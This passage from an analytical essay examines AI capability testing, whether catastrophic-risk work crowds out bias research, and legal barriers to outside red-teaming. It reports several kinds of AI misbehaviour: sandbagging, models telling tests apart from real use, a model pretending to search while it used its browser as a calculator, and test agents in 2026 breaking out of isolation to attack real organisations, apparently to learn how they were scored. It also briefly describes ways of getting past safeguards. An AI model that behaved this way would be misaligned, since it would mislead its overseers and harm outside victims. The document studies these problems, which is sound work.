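None of this shows what an expert could do. A trained virologist can spot bad answers and ask better questions, so the same model might help her much more, or she might not need it. The trial also doesn't show what later models could do, since it used those available in the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Participants had an easier task than real plotters in that they didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, but they had only eight weeks,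 and a determined group could take longer and learn to use the models properly.

### Tests meant to rule danger out

Capability testers can reply that a test before release is meant to rule out danger, not to predict what usually happens. It therefore needs sensitivity most, the ability to catch every dangerous model. Suppose 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test flags all 5 along with 20 harmless ones. Only one in five flagged models is dangerous, so the test predicts harm poorly, but every model it clears is safe. On this view, biology tests that exaggerate a model's usefulness are better than ones that understate it, although they lead to some unnecessary restrictions on students and researchers.

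This is a good reason not to judge a capability test by how well it predicts ordinary use. But it is hard to show that a real test is as sensitive as the imaginary one. Medical researchers can try a screening test on patients known to have the disease, but evaluators have no set of models known to have caused a catastrophe.

There is evidence that some tests miss much of what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the examples of a common software flaw. Another team gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. To rule out misuse, evaluators have to be better than attackers at eliciting dangerous abilities, which is much easier if the attackers are amateurs than if they are a government. Access to versions without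 safeguards helps evaluators, but they lose that advantage if the developer publishes the model's parameters or somebody steals them.

AI Snake Oil also questions whether developers are motivated to search hard for dangerous uses. A developer that does may find one it can't block, and would then have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have observed this in experiments. Summerfield and colleagues point out that in one widely cited experiment, the researchers had told the models to give wrong answers. That shows models can sandbag, which is enough to worry someone who relies on a test that found no dangerous capability, but it doesn't show that they do so unprompted.

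*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three requirements for drawing conclusions about deployment from a test. Testers need enough attempts to detect a difference that matters, inputs that represent real use, and some reason to think the result extends beyond the questions asked. A test meant to rule out danger can relax only the requirement for representative inputs, because it should concentrate on the worst cases. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety could differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test, so a developer that used only one format could clear a model that would have been flagged in the other.

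Evaluators have acknowledged these limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit concerned with losing control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results informative "outside of the specific settings" of a test. Anka Reuel of Stanford said that results become less dependable as evaluators move from single models to systems and groups of agents, which are closer to what people actually use. Testing whole systems may therefore not be enough to solve the problem. Mallen still thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models were not cheating on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals, and Conrad Stosz of Transluce called evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has.

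### Comparing forecasts with what happened

Developers could make the dispute less abstract by forecasting how a model will behave and then checking the forecast. OpenAI has tried this for fairly ordinary misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations from which OpenAI had removed identifying details, deleted the old model's last reply, and had the new model replace it. They counted how often the new replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. After the new model's release, they made the same counts in its real conversations.

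One advantage of the simulated conversations is that they look much less like tests than conventional evaluations do. When the researchers asked a model to sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. Summerfield and colleagues caution that a model that can tell transcripts apart does not necessarily know when it is being tested, but a difference this obvious could still affect its behaviour.

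The forecasts were better than those from OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. For types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. But overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. In one case, Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They attribute the error more to differences between the simulated and real software than to changes in what users asked.

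OpenAI ran the study on its own products, with its own models as graders, so an independent replication would be valuable. Outsiders can run a rougher version. With public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent private ones, the method still correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Simulating conversations can't settle the argument about catastrophes. If a disastrous reply occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. The absence of disasters after release wouldn't prove a warning wrong either. If a developer restricts a model after an alarming test and no attack follows, the test may have been mistaken or the restrictions may have worked.

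Forecasts of intermediate results avoid some of this difficulty. Before a release, evaluators could predict how much a model will help novices in a laboratory, or how far it will get against a network that people are defending, and someone else could run the experiment. In a companion exercise to the biology trial, subject-matter experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would finish the core sequence. Both figures were too high, and the models did not provide the large advantage the forecasters expected.

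## Whether regulation should start from documented or anticipated harms

The experts who forecast the biology trial's results could check their forecasts when it ended, but nobody can check a forecast of a catastrophe as safely. Regulators have limited staff and money, so they have to decide how much to devote to harms that may never happen while other harms already have victims.

### The argument for each starting point

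A regulator that starts with documented harms can tell whether its rules are working. Researchers could count the patients whom health software ranked too low, find the cause and measure the effect of a fix, because those patients were already ill. Regulators cannot check forecasts of disaster in this way. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already doing harm.

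The argument for acting on anticipated harms is that waiting for a confirmed catastrophe means acting too late to prevent it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, argues from ordinary risk management that the larger a possible disaster, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. For example, an accident that would kill 10 million people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year would cause an average of 10,000 deaths a year, enough to justify a lot of prevention.

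Nobody knows the chance of an AI catastrophe. For one that would kill 10 million people, an annual chance of 1 in 100 means an average of 100,000 deaths a year, while a chance of 1 in 10 million means an average of one. This uncertainty is a good reason for investigation and testing, which are fairly cheap, but a weaker reason for expensive restrictions.

Some people who fear extinction go much further. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark, who was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true, but it justifies neglecting surveillance only if working on it makes extinction more likely.

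Waiting for documented harm also has a less obvious drawback, because someone has to look for a harm before anyone can document it. The health software was already scoring patients when Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the records that exposed its bias. A regulator that acted only on proof would not have acted before then.

The two kinds of harm may also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing systems could worsen other threats to humanity. For example, false AI-generated medical advice might weaken a country's response to a pandemic. Because the paper describes possible mechanisms without estimating the size of their effects, it supports working on both kinds of harm but not any particular division of a regulator's budget between them.

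### Growth and crowding out

The disagreement is largely about whether regulators can address both documented and anticipated harms. Critics of the focus on catastrophe think that in practice they can't, because concern about unlikely disasters uses up talent, money and attention that present harms need. Roytburg and Miller call this the "distraction argument".

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this claim into steps and argues that each needs causal evidence. One step is the critics' claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, but the success of ChatGPT could have caused both the talk and the investment. Even if the talk did attract investment, critics would still have to show that the investment drew attention away from present harms.

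Growth in one kind of testing is also easy to mistake for the crowding out of another. Suppose an agency has 20 people testing for bias and 20 testing for cyber risks. If it hires 60 more cyber testers, bias testers fall from half of the staff to a fifth, but they can do as much work as before. If it instead moves ten bias testers to cyber work, it has crowded out bias testing. Hiring the 60 cyber testers could also crowd out bias testing if the agency would otherwise have spent that money on bias.

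The claim could be true of government budgets and false of public opinion, so each area needs its own evidence.

### Public concern

The best experiments have been done on members of the public. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for three online studies. Some participants read five news headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

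Reading about extinction made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently make them less concerned about present harms, which they still considered more likely than a catastrophe. In the first study, it slightly increased their belief that AI could cause present harms.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. In the third and largest study, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance.

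This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim. But participants saw the headlines only once, and they could rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas a minister with time for only one AI bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence about individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

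Warnings about extinction may not draw much public attention away from other AI harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have failed to mobilize people for long, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Most of the researchers work for organizations that want to influence public opinion on AI, so an independent test would be useful.

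### Research papers

Silva and Oduro examined whether safety research had displaced ethics research. They analysed 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted from 2020 to 2025. They used a language model to classify each paper from its title and abstract. "Safety" meant work on making highly capable systems behave as intended, understanding them or preventing their misuse. "Ethics" meant work on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

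| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 (0.2%) | 69 (0.3%) |

The number of safety papers grew very fast and overtook the number of ethics papers in 2025, but safety does not seem to have displaced ethics overall. Ethics papers nearly quadrupled from 2020 to 2025 while the total number of papers roughly tripled, so the ethics share rose. The seven technical conferences show some sign of displacement, because the share of ethics papers there had fallen to 4.2% by 2025, though their number was still much higher than in 2020.

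The study also found that only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. A large gap was almost guaranteed, because Silva and Oduro had defined ethics as research on harm to people and told the model not to count catastrophic risk alone as such a harm. The figures show that safety researchers seldom discuss present victims, but not that they ignore harm altogether.

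Silva and Oduro also report that 1.3% of safety papers dealt with catastrophic risk. These 28 papers fall into four narrow categories: dangerous capability evaluations, biological risk, scheming, and ways to control a model that may be working against its developers. The figure understates the amount of relevant research, because much of the other safety work, such as making models resist attacks or understanding their internal workings, could also help prevent a catastrophe.

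Little of this growth came from capability testing. Only 11 papers in six years were mainly dangerous capability evaluations, while 178 ethics papers were mainly about auditing. The comparison understates capability testers' work, because they often publish on their own websites, which the study left out. Still, so few papers could hardly have crowded out auditing research at these conferences.

Using a language model also introduces error. Silva and Oduro checked a sample with a second model, measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two models scored 0.89 on which papers belonged in the study and 0.70 on whether an abstract mentioned harm to people, but only 0.46 on whether safety or ethics was a main concern of a paper, a judgement that helped determine the totals. One of the researchers reviewed 131 disagreements and agreed with the study's original labels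 in 96.

The definition of safety matters more than these errors. Roytburg and Miller defined it more broadly than Silva and Oduro did, including general reliability and explanations of how models work. Among the papers in both collections, Silva and Oduro's model classified as safety only 27.3% of those that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, while it agreed on 81.1% of those they had called ethics. The claim that safety has overtaken ethics therefore depends on which papers count as safety.

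Roytburg and Miller's own study of who writes papers with whom found that most collaboration stays within one field. It also measured how many co-authorship links separate safety researchers from ethics researchers. Five links or fewer connected 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller assigned the field labels at random.

They also describe contact between the fields as fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the two fields. But the figure was still 52.9% when field labels were assigned at random, so most of this dependence on a few people has little to do with the divide. Separation also isn't evidence that one field is crowding out the other, since both can prosper without writing papers together.

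These objections don't defeat Silva and Oduro's main argument, because it is about what "safety" means. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities in its abstract. Some papers found that software for detecting toxic language, which developers use for safety, harms speakers of African American English, but they presented this as an ethics problem. If a law requires companies to test for "safety" in the narrow sense, it can leave out racial harm even if ethics research is thriving.

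### What companies test and publish

Companies' own policies already make this distinction. According to Silva and Oduro, most developers of frontier models have frameworks that set out what must happen when a model becomes too dangerous in areas such as cyberattacks, but have no comparable rules for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. Under its framework, NVIDIA refers cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee.

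In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports released with new models, and 248 later sources, on the seven categories of social impact that Solaiman and colleagues had proposed. A category scored 0 if a report left it out and 3 if the report described an evaluation in enough detail to understand it. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

Part of that gap comes from the method. The researchers found outside studies by searching for each subject, so those studies all covered it, while developers got a zero for every subject they skipped. Changes over time are more useful for judging crowding out. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reporting on environmental impact dropped sharply across the industry after the third quarter of 2023.

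The timing is consistent with the distraction argument, because governments and companies turned to catastrophic risk that autumn. But a company can test a model's hacking ability without neglecting carbon emissions, and the people Reuel and colleagues interviewed gave other reasons for neglecting bias and the environment. One developer's representative said that bias was not a priority, and that "given the current political climate" the company played it down. Another said companies kept quiet about their environmental impact because they didn't want to look bad.

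The decline in bias reporting was also uneven. The average score was 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 in the third, its highest since early 2023. Each quarter covers at most a couple of dozen models, so a few companies can change the average. Reuel and colleagues left out capability tests by groups such as METR, so their data can't be used to tell whether companies that did more of those tests did less work on bias.

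### New mandates for the British and American institutes

Governments have made the clearest choices between documented and anticipated harms. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which its technology department called a "reset" (DSIT, 2025). The government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025). Fifteen months earlier, at the Bletchley summit, Britain had agreed that tests of new models should cover harms to society.

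Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Fraud and child sexual abuse already have many victims. A new team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crimes including the use of AI to make abuse images, according to ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*. Britain therefore kept some documented harms in the institute's remit alongside anticipated ones, but excluded bias.

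It is unclear how much the institute gave up. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, and Kyle said its work "won't change". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was among those who objected in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. AI Now saw a turn towards defence, citing the institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory. Settling whether the change crowded out work on bias would require comparing the institute's projects and staff before and after it.

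In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). Its evaluations would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", MeriTalk reported.

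These decisions are the best evidence that official testing has narrowed, but they only weakly support the claim that fear of extinction caused it. Kyle wanted to "unleash AI and grow the economy", and Lutnick wanted to free companies from restrictions. Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institute's name. Political hostility to regulation, and to work on discrimination in particular, would explain the changes at least as well as fear of extinction does.

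### Evidence that would show crowding out

To show that work on catastrophic risk crowds out work on discrimination, researchers would need to track funding and staff. They could check whether funders that took up catastrophic risk cut their grants for work on discrimination, or whether companies moved staff from bias teams to capability teams. The distraction argument would be much stronger if developers that adopted capability tests then reduced their bias reporting more than similar developers that had not. A decline in reporting that began before the tests were adopted would count against it.

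Legislators' time may be the scarcest resource. A clear example of competition for it would be sponsors dropping a bill on hiring software to make room for one on frontier models, especially if they gave that as the reason. Such competition can't be measured by counting papers, because research can flourish while legislators ignore it.

### The break-ins of 2026

The distinction between documented and anticipated harm became less clear in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity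 tests*, 2026).

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues listed escape onto other computers among the abilities to test AI models for. Many critics then considered such fears science fiction. An unauthorized attack by AI agents on a real company is now a documented harm. Because testing led to the attack, it also weakens the assumption that testing a model is much safer than releasing it.

The break-ins fell far short of what Shevlane and colleagues meant by "extreme" harm. The agents were already working on hacking tasks, so the incidents don't show how often agents would attack someone during ordinary office work. They also don't show that an agent could keep control of a network once people began removing it, or that it would try to. Anyone who uses the incidents to estimate the chance of a catastrophe still has to guess how likely each later step is.

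The incidents are most useful to regulators as a reason to adopt rules that don't depend on such guesses. Regulators could require companies to isolate their tests properly, report every escape and compensate the victims. The damage already done would justify these rules even to someone who dismisses the risk of extinction, and the rules would also make a larger accident less likely. The reporting system that Raji and colleagues proposed for harmful algorithms could also collect these cases.

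This approach works less well for biological weapons. Regulators can learn from a failed or small break-in, but an engineered virus might cause an epidemic the first time anyone released it. Here regulators have to rely on laboratory trials, capability tests and forecasts, despite their weaknesses.

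## Legal barriers to testing without the company's permission

To document a harm, researchers must examine the system that causes it, and the system's owner may not want them to. The accountability tradition has therefore always relied on testing without permission. If landlords in the housing discrimination tests of the 1970s had known which applicants were testers, they could have treated those applicants well. A company that agrees to a test can also pick a friendly tester, narrow the questions or keep the results private.

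Capability testers usually test models before release with the developer's agreement, but outsiders keep finding weaknesses afterwards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists some that matter to both traditions. Researchers have bypassed models' safeguards by writing in languages that are rare online, and have removed safeguards by fine-tuning a model through the developer's own service.

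In the United States, someone who tests an AI system without the company's permission may violate a computer-misuse law, a copyright law or a contract. Testers who violate none of these may still lose the account they need for their work.

### When breaking a website's rules is a crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids accessing a computer without authorization or beyond what one's authorization allows. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. For decades it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms of service made access unauthorized. If it did, a researcher who ran an ordinary sock puppet audit by creating a false profile on a job site was committing a federal crime.

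Christian Sandvig, whose 2014 paper set out that design, and other researchers sued the US government over the question in 2016. They wanted to create fictitious job seekers and employers to test whether employment sites discriminated. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms was not by itself a crime under the act. The researchers' plan was therefore legal, and the court dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the Constitution protected their work.

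A year later the Supreme Court narrowed the act for everyone. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had used his valid password to look up a licence plate for money. The court ruled that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but left open whether a contract can block access or only a technical barrier can.

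The two rulings greatly reduced the legal risk for a researcher with a working account. They offer less protection to a researcher who continues after the company has blocked her, because her access then looks more clearly unauthorized. The Department of Justice added some protection in 2022 with a policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as work on security flaws, so it is unclear whether a study of racial bias qualifies. It also doesn't stop a company from suing.

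### X's suits over copied posts

Most platforms forbid scraping (using software to copy data from a website). Scraping anyway can be a breach of contract even when it isn't a crime.

X, Elon Musk's social media company, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in July 2023 after the nonprofit used scraped posts in research criticizing the platform. X accused the group of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers. CCDH had accepted the platform's terms when it opened an account in 2019. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that these terms prohibited scraping without consent but did not define scraping. The judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", as Kolodny reported in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*.

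X appealed. According to MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024), the company complains that the judge turned an ordinary contract claim for economic loss into a defamation claim it had never made. The argument is a serious one because a business can normally sue a customer who breaks an agreement and causes it to lose money. But advertisers would have left because of what CCDH published, and copying the posts did X little obvious harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* describes a brief it filed with other civil liberties groups, which argued that companies should not be able to use contract claims to collect damages for criticism.

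A ruling on those grounds would still leave the ban on scraping in place. The NYU Engelberg Center reports that, for the appeal, the groups went further and asked the court to treat such a ban as void when a platform uses it against researchers who collect public information to support speech on matters of public interest. *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the appeal judges heard the case on 30 September 2026 and appeared sceptical of X. One questioned X's claim for damages, and another doubted that anyone could be liable for publishing true information.

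X also lost an early ruling against Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data. In May 2024 a different judge ruled that copyright law, not a platform's terms, should generally govern the copying of public posts, though he allowed X to amend its claims (Law360's *Data Scraper Prevails In Spat With X Corp., Judge Finds Copyright Preemption* (2024)). The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that the judge drew on an earlier appeals court ruling about LinkedIn, in which the court warned of "information monopolies" if platforms alone decided who could collect data they show to the public.

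These rulings are less useful to someone testing a chatbot. Anyone can see posts on X, but a chatbot's answer goes only to one logged-in user. To collect many answers, a researcher has to generate them, which requires an account that stays open.

### Losing access without a lawsuit

Disabling researchers' accounts is a much easier way for a platform to stop research than the one X tried. Facebook did this in August 2021 to researchers at New York University who were studying political advertising. Volunteers had installed a browser extension that recorded the ads Facebook showed them and the reasons it gave for showing them, a method close to the crowdsourced design that Sandvig and colleagues had thought the safest. Facebook said a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required it to act. An FTC official publicly replied that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from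 making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, but the researchers had already lost their access.

In August 2024 Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used for years to see which public posts were spreading. The closure did not depend on anyone breaking a rule. Meta offered a replacement, but researchers had to apply for access, and most news organizations did not qualify.

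American law gives banned researchers little help in getting their accounts restored. In October 2026, an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a Canadian news site's claim that Meta had broken their agreement by cancelling its Facebook account (Konnath, 2026, *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*). The court treated the cancellation as a publisher's decision, which a federal law on online content protects. However, the news site was not doing research, and courts may not extend the same protection to a company that sells access to its own AI model.

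### The Copyright Office's refusal

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers bypass access controls to look for bias in generative AI and share their methods. The Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics supported a broader exemption for research on whether AI is trustworthy.

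The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) reviews the obstacles described by researchers seeking an exemption. The office recommended refusing the exemption in October 2024, mainly because it thought the researchers probably didn't need it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, agreed with most of the office's reasoning but wanted the exemption granted anyway.

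| Obstacle | How a tester gets past it | Copyright Office: does section 1201 forbid this? | NTIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company has closed the tester's account | Opens a new one | No | Agrees |
| The company limits the number of queries | Spaces them out automatically | No | Agrees |
| The model refuses certain requests | Words the request more cleverly | Probably not | Disagrees if the model then reveals its hidden instructions |

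The office reasoned that the safeguards behind a chatbot's refusals don't work like a lock, because a practically endless variety of prompts can get past them without a key or password. The system also processes a cleverly worded prompt like any other, so the user hasn't disabled anything. The office even thought an exemption could do harm by implying that similar research without one was illegal.

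The office also found the evidence of deterrence weak. Researchers testing Baidu's Ernie chatbot had cut back their experiment because repeated attempts led to account suspensions, but they had not mentioned copyright law. Nobody had named a project that a researcher gave up because of section 1201. The office pointed to several published studies of such attacks, which are relevant but can't show whether legal risk stopped other studies from starting. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers' fears based on informal conversations with people who do this work, and acknowledge that their sample leaves out anyone whom the legal risk deterred altogether. A survey that included those people would be better evidence than either side had.

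The Librarian accepted the recommendation. According to Levy's report for Bloomberg Law, *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*, the main reason was that researchers' troubles came from the companies that control the platforms, so an exemption from copyright law wouldn't solve them. The same rule renewed, without opposition, the exemption for good-faith security research (Federal Register (2024)), which covers someone looking for a security flaw in a voting machine. Researchers looking for racial bias in a chatbot have no such explicit exemption, only an official opinion that they probably don't need one, and courts don't have to follow that opinion.

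### What changed with frontier models

Testing a chatbot's safeguards usually means trying to bypass them. To find out whether a chatbot will write racist abuse, a researcher has to ask it to, which the developer's usage policy forbids. *Gender Shades* did not face this problem because it tested products by submitting portraits, which they were designed to analyse.

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers. They knew of researchers losing accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. They found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he tested whether its image generator copied protected work. It then banned the other accounts he opened to finish the project, and did not refund his subscriptions. In its terms, the company warned anyone whose infringement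 cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

Researchers who fear a ban may also choose safer subjects. Longpre and colleagues describe people testing text instead of images, or mild requests instead of dangerous ones, because they need their accounts for other work. If this is common, outsiders will do the least testing where the possible harm is greatest. Many researchers prefer models they can download, because no company can cut off their access, but most of the public uses other models.

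*Testing the Black Box* (Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues, 2026), a more recent attempt, shows how the barriers combine. The study was designed to test whether popular chatbots give different health advice to different people, with a particular focus on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. The researchers invented users who differed in location, beliefs and social circumstances, and wrote conversations for them based on established questionnaires about subjects such as vaccination. Simple factual questions produced stable answers that hid the sycophancy, which was more likely to appear over several turns, for example when a patient keeps insisting that his chest pain is nothing.

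Terms of service, query limits and software that detects automated users all restricted automated testing, and long conversations are slow to run by hand. Suppose a chatbot wrongly reassures patients in 10% of conversations with one group and 12% with another. Researchers would need about 3,800 conversations with each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. At 100 conversations a day across both groups, that would take 76 days.

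The product may well change in the meantime. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after users complained of excessive flattery, so a study of sycophancy that began while the update was live would have finished on a different model. Developers often change consumer products without publishing a version number, so nobody can repeat the study or confirm that a fault is gone.

Developers also sell access through a programming interface (API), which makes automated testing much easier. But a model reached through an API may lack the memory of earlier chats, the location data and the extra filters that shape what an ordinary user sees. Gorijavolu and colleagues could not find out which of these signals affected the answers, or reliably return a browser session to a clean state. Their paper describes one team's difficulties and does not count blocked tests, but anyone comparing the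 answers two patients receive would face the same uncertainty.

### Safe harbors and flaw reports

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers voluntarily make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbor, in which a company promises not to sue good-faith researchers who follow published rules. Those rules would require testers to report flaws promptly, keep them confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and leave other people's data alone. The second is a technical safe harbor, in which the company promises to try not to suspend such researchers' accounts and to restore any it suspends by mistake. An open letter published with the proposal asked companies for the same protections, and more than 100 people had signed it at its launch.

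The proposal offers two ways to tell researchers from impostors. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for how they used their accounts, much as the University of Michigan already acts as an intermediary for research on Meta's user data. Or the company could keep control of access but let people appeal a suspension, preferably to an independent reviewer.

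Several developers already had safe harbors in 2024, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as breaking into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which makes their protection less dependable the more a finding embarrasses the company. OpenAI went furthest by extending its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, though the exact scope remained unclear. Two years later, Gorijavolu and colleagues still saw no reliable way to get permission for a study like theirs.

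Even a generous promise from a company covers only its own legal claims. It can't prevent prosecution, and in some places it is a crime to generate certain images, even to test whether a model will produce them. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to write guidance, and where necessary laws, for that kind of testing.

A protected researcher also needs somewhere to send the results. Software companies have established routines for this, but Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind told the 2024 workshop on outside evaluation that with AI he had no routine beyond posting a paper online. If a flaw lies in a model built into many companies' products, it isn't clear whom to warn. Freedom to Tinker reports that Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a possible remedy called coordinated flaw disclosure. Developers would publish a fuller model card describing what the system should do, and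 an adjudicator would settle disputes over whether a reported behaviour counted as a flaw. The panel that judged hackers' reports on the OLMo model worked in a similar way. This arrangement suits AI better than a security hotline would, because a developer can deny that an answer is biased much more easily than that a stolen password is a problem.

### The companies' reasons for refusing

Companies have better reasons for restricting outsiders than the X case might suggest, and the first is privacy. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic used a personality quiz to collect data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never taken it, and the data reached a political consultancy. This gave Facebook good reason to be wary of researchers. Chatbots raise the same concern, since Carlini has shown that an attacker can make a model reveal personal information from its training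 data.

Criminals can also claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbor wouldn't help them, because it protects only people who can later show that they followed the rules. That is a good answer for insults, bias and most misinformation, but a poor one for help with a biological weapon, where a finding of bad faith would come too late. For the most dangerous subjects, approval in advance is the better of the two routes, even though it leaves out people without the backing of a university or nonprofit.

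The remaining worry is that outsiders will copy the model. A Stanford team imitated ChatGPT by training LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model, and Carlini has described attacks that steal parts of a commercial model through its ordinary interface. An audit that sends a chatbot thousands of questions and saves every answer can look much like copying to the company.

These are reasons to attach conditions to research. A developer could let auditors collect answers but forbid using those answers to train a competing model, and could require auditors to store personal data securely. None of the three reasons justifies banning a researcher because the findings are unwelcome, but a company that alone decides who counts as a genuine researcher can always cite one of them to defend such a ban.

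### Europe's right to data, and where it stops

Under Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, regulators can order large online platforms and search engines to give researchers internal data. The law applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator and must use the data to study "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. The company can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. A separate provision gives researchers, including those at nonprofits, access to data that is already public.

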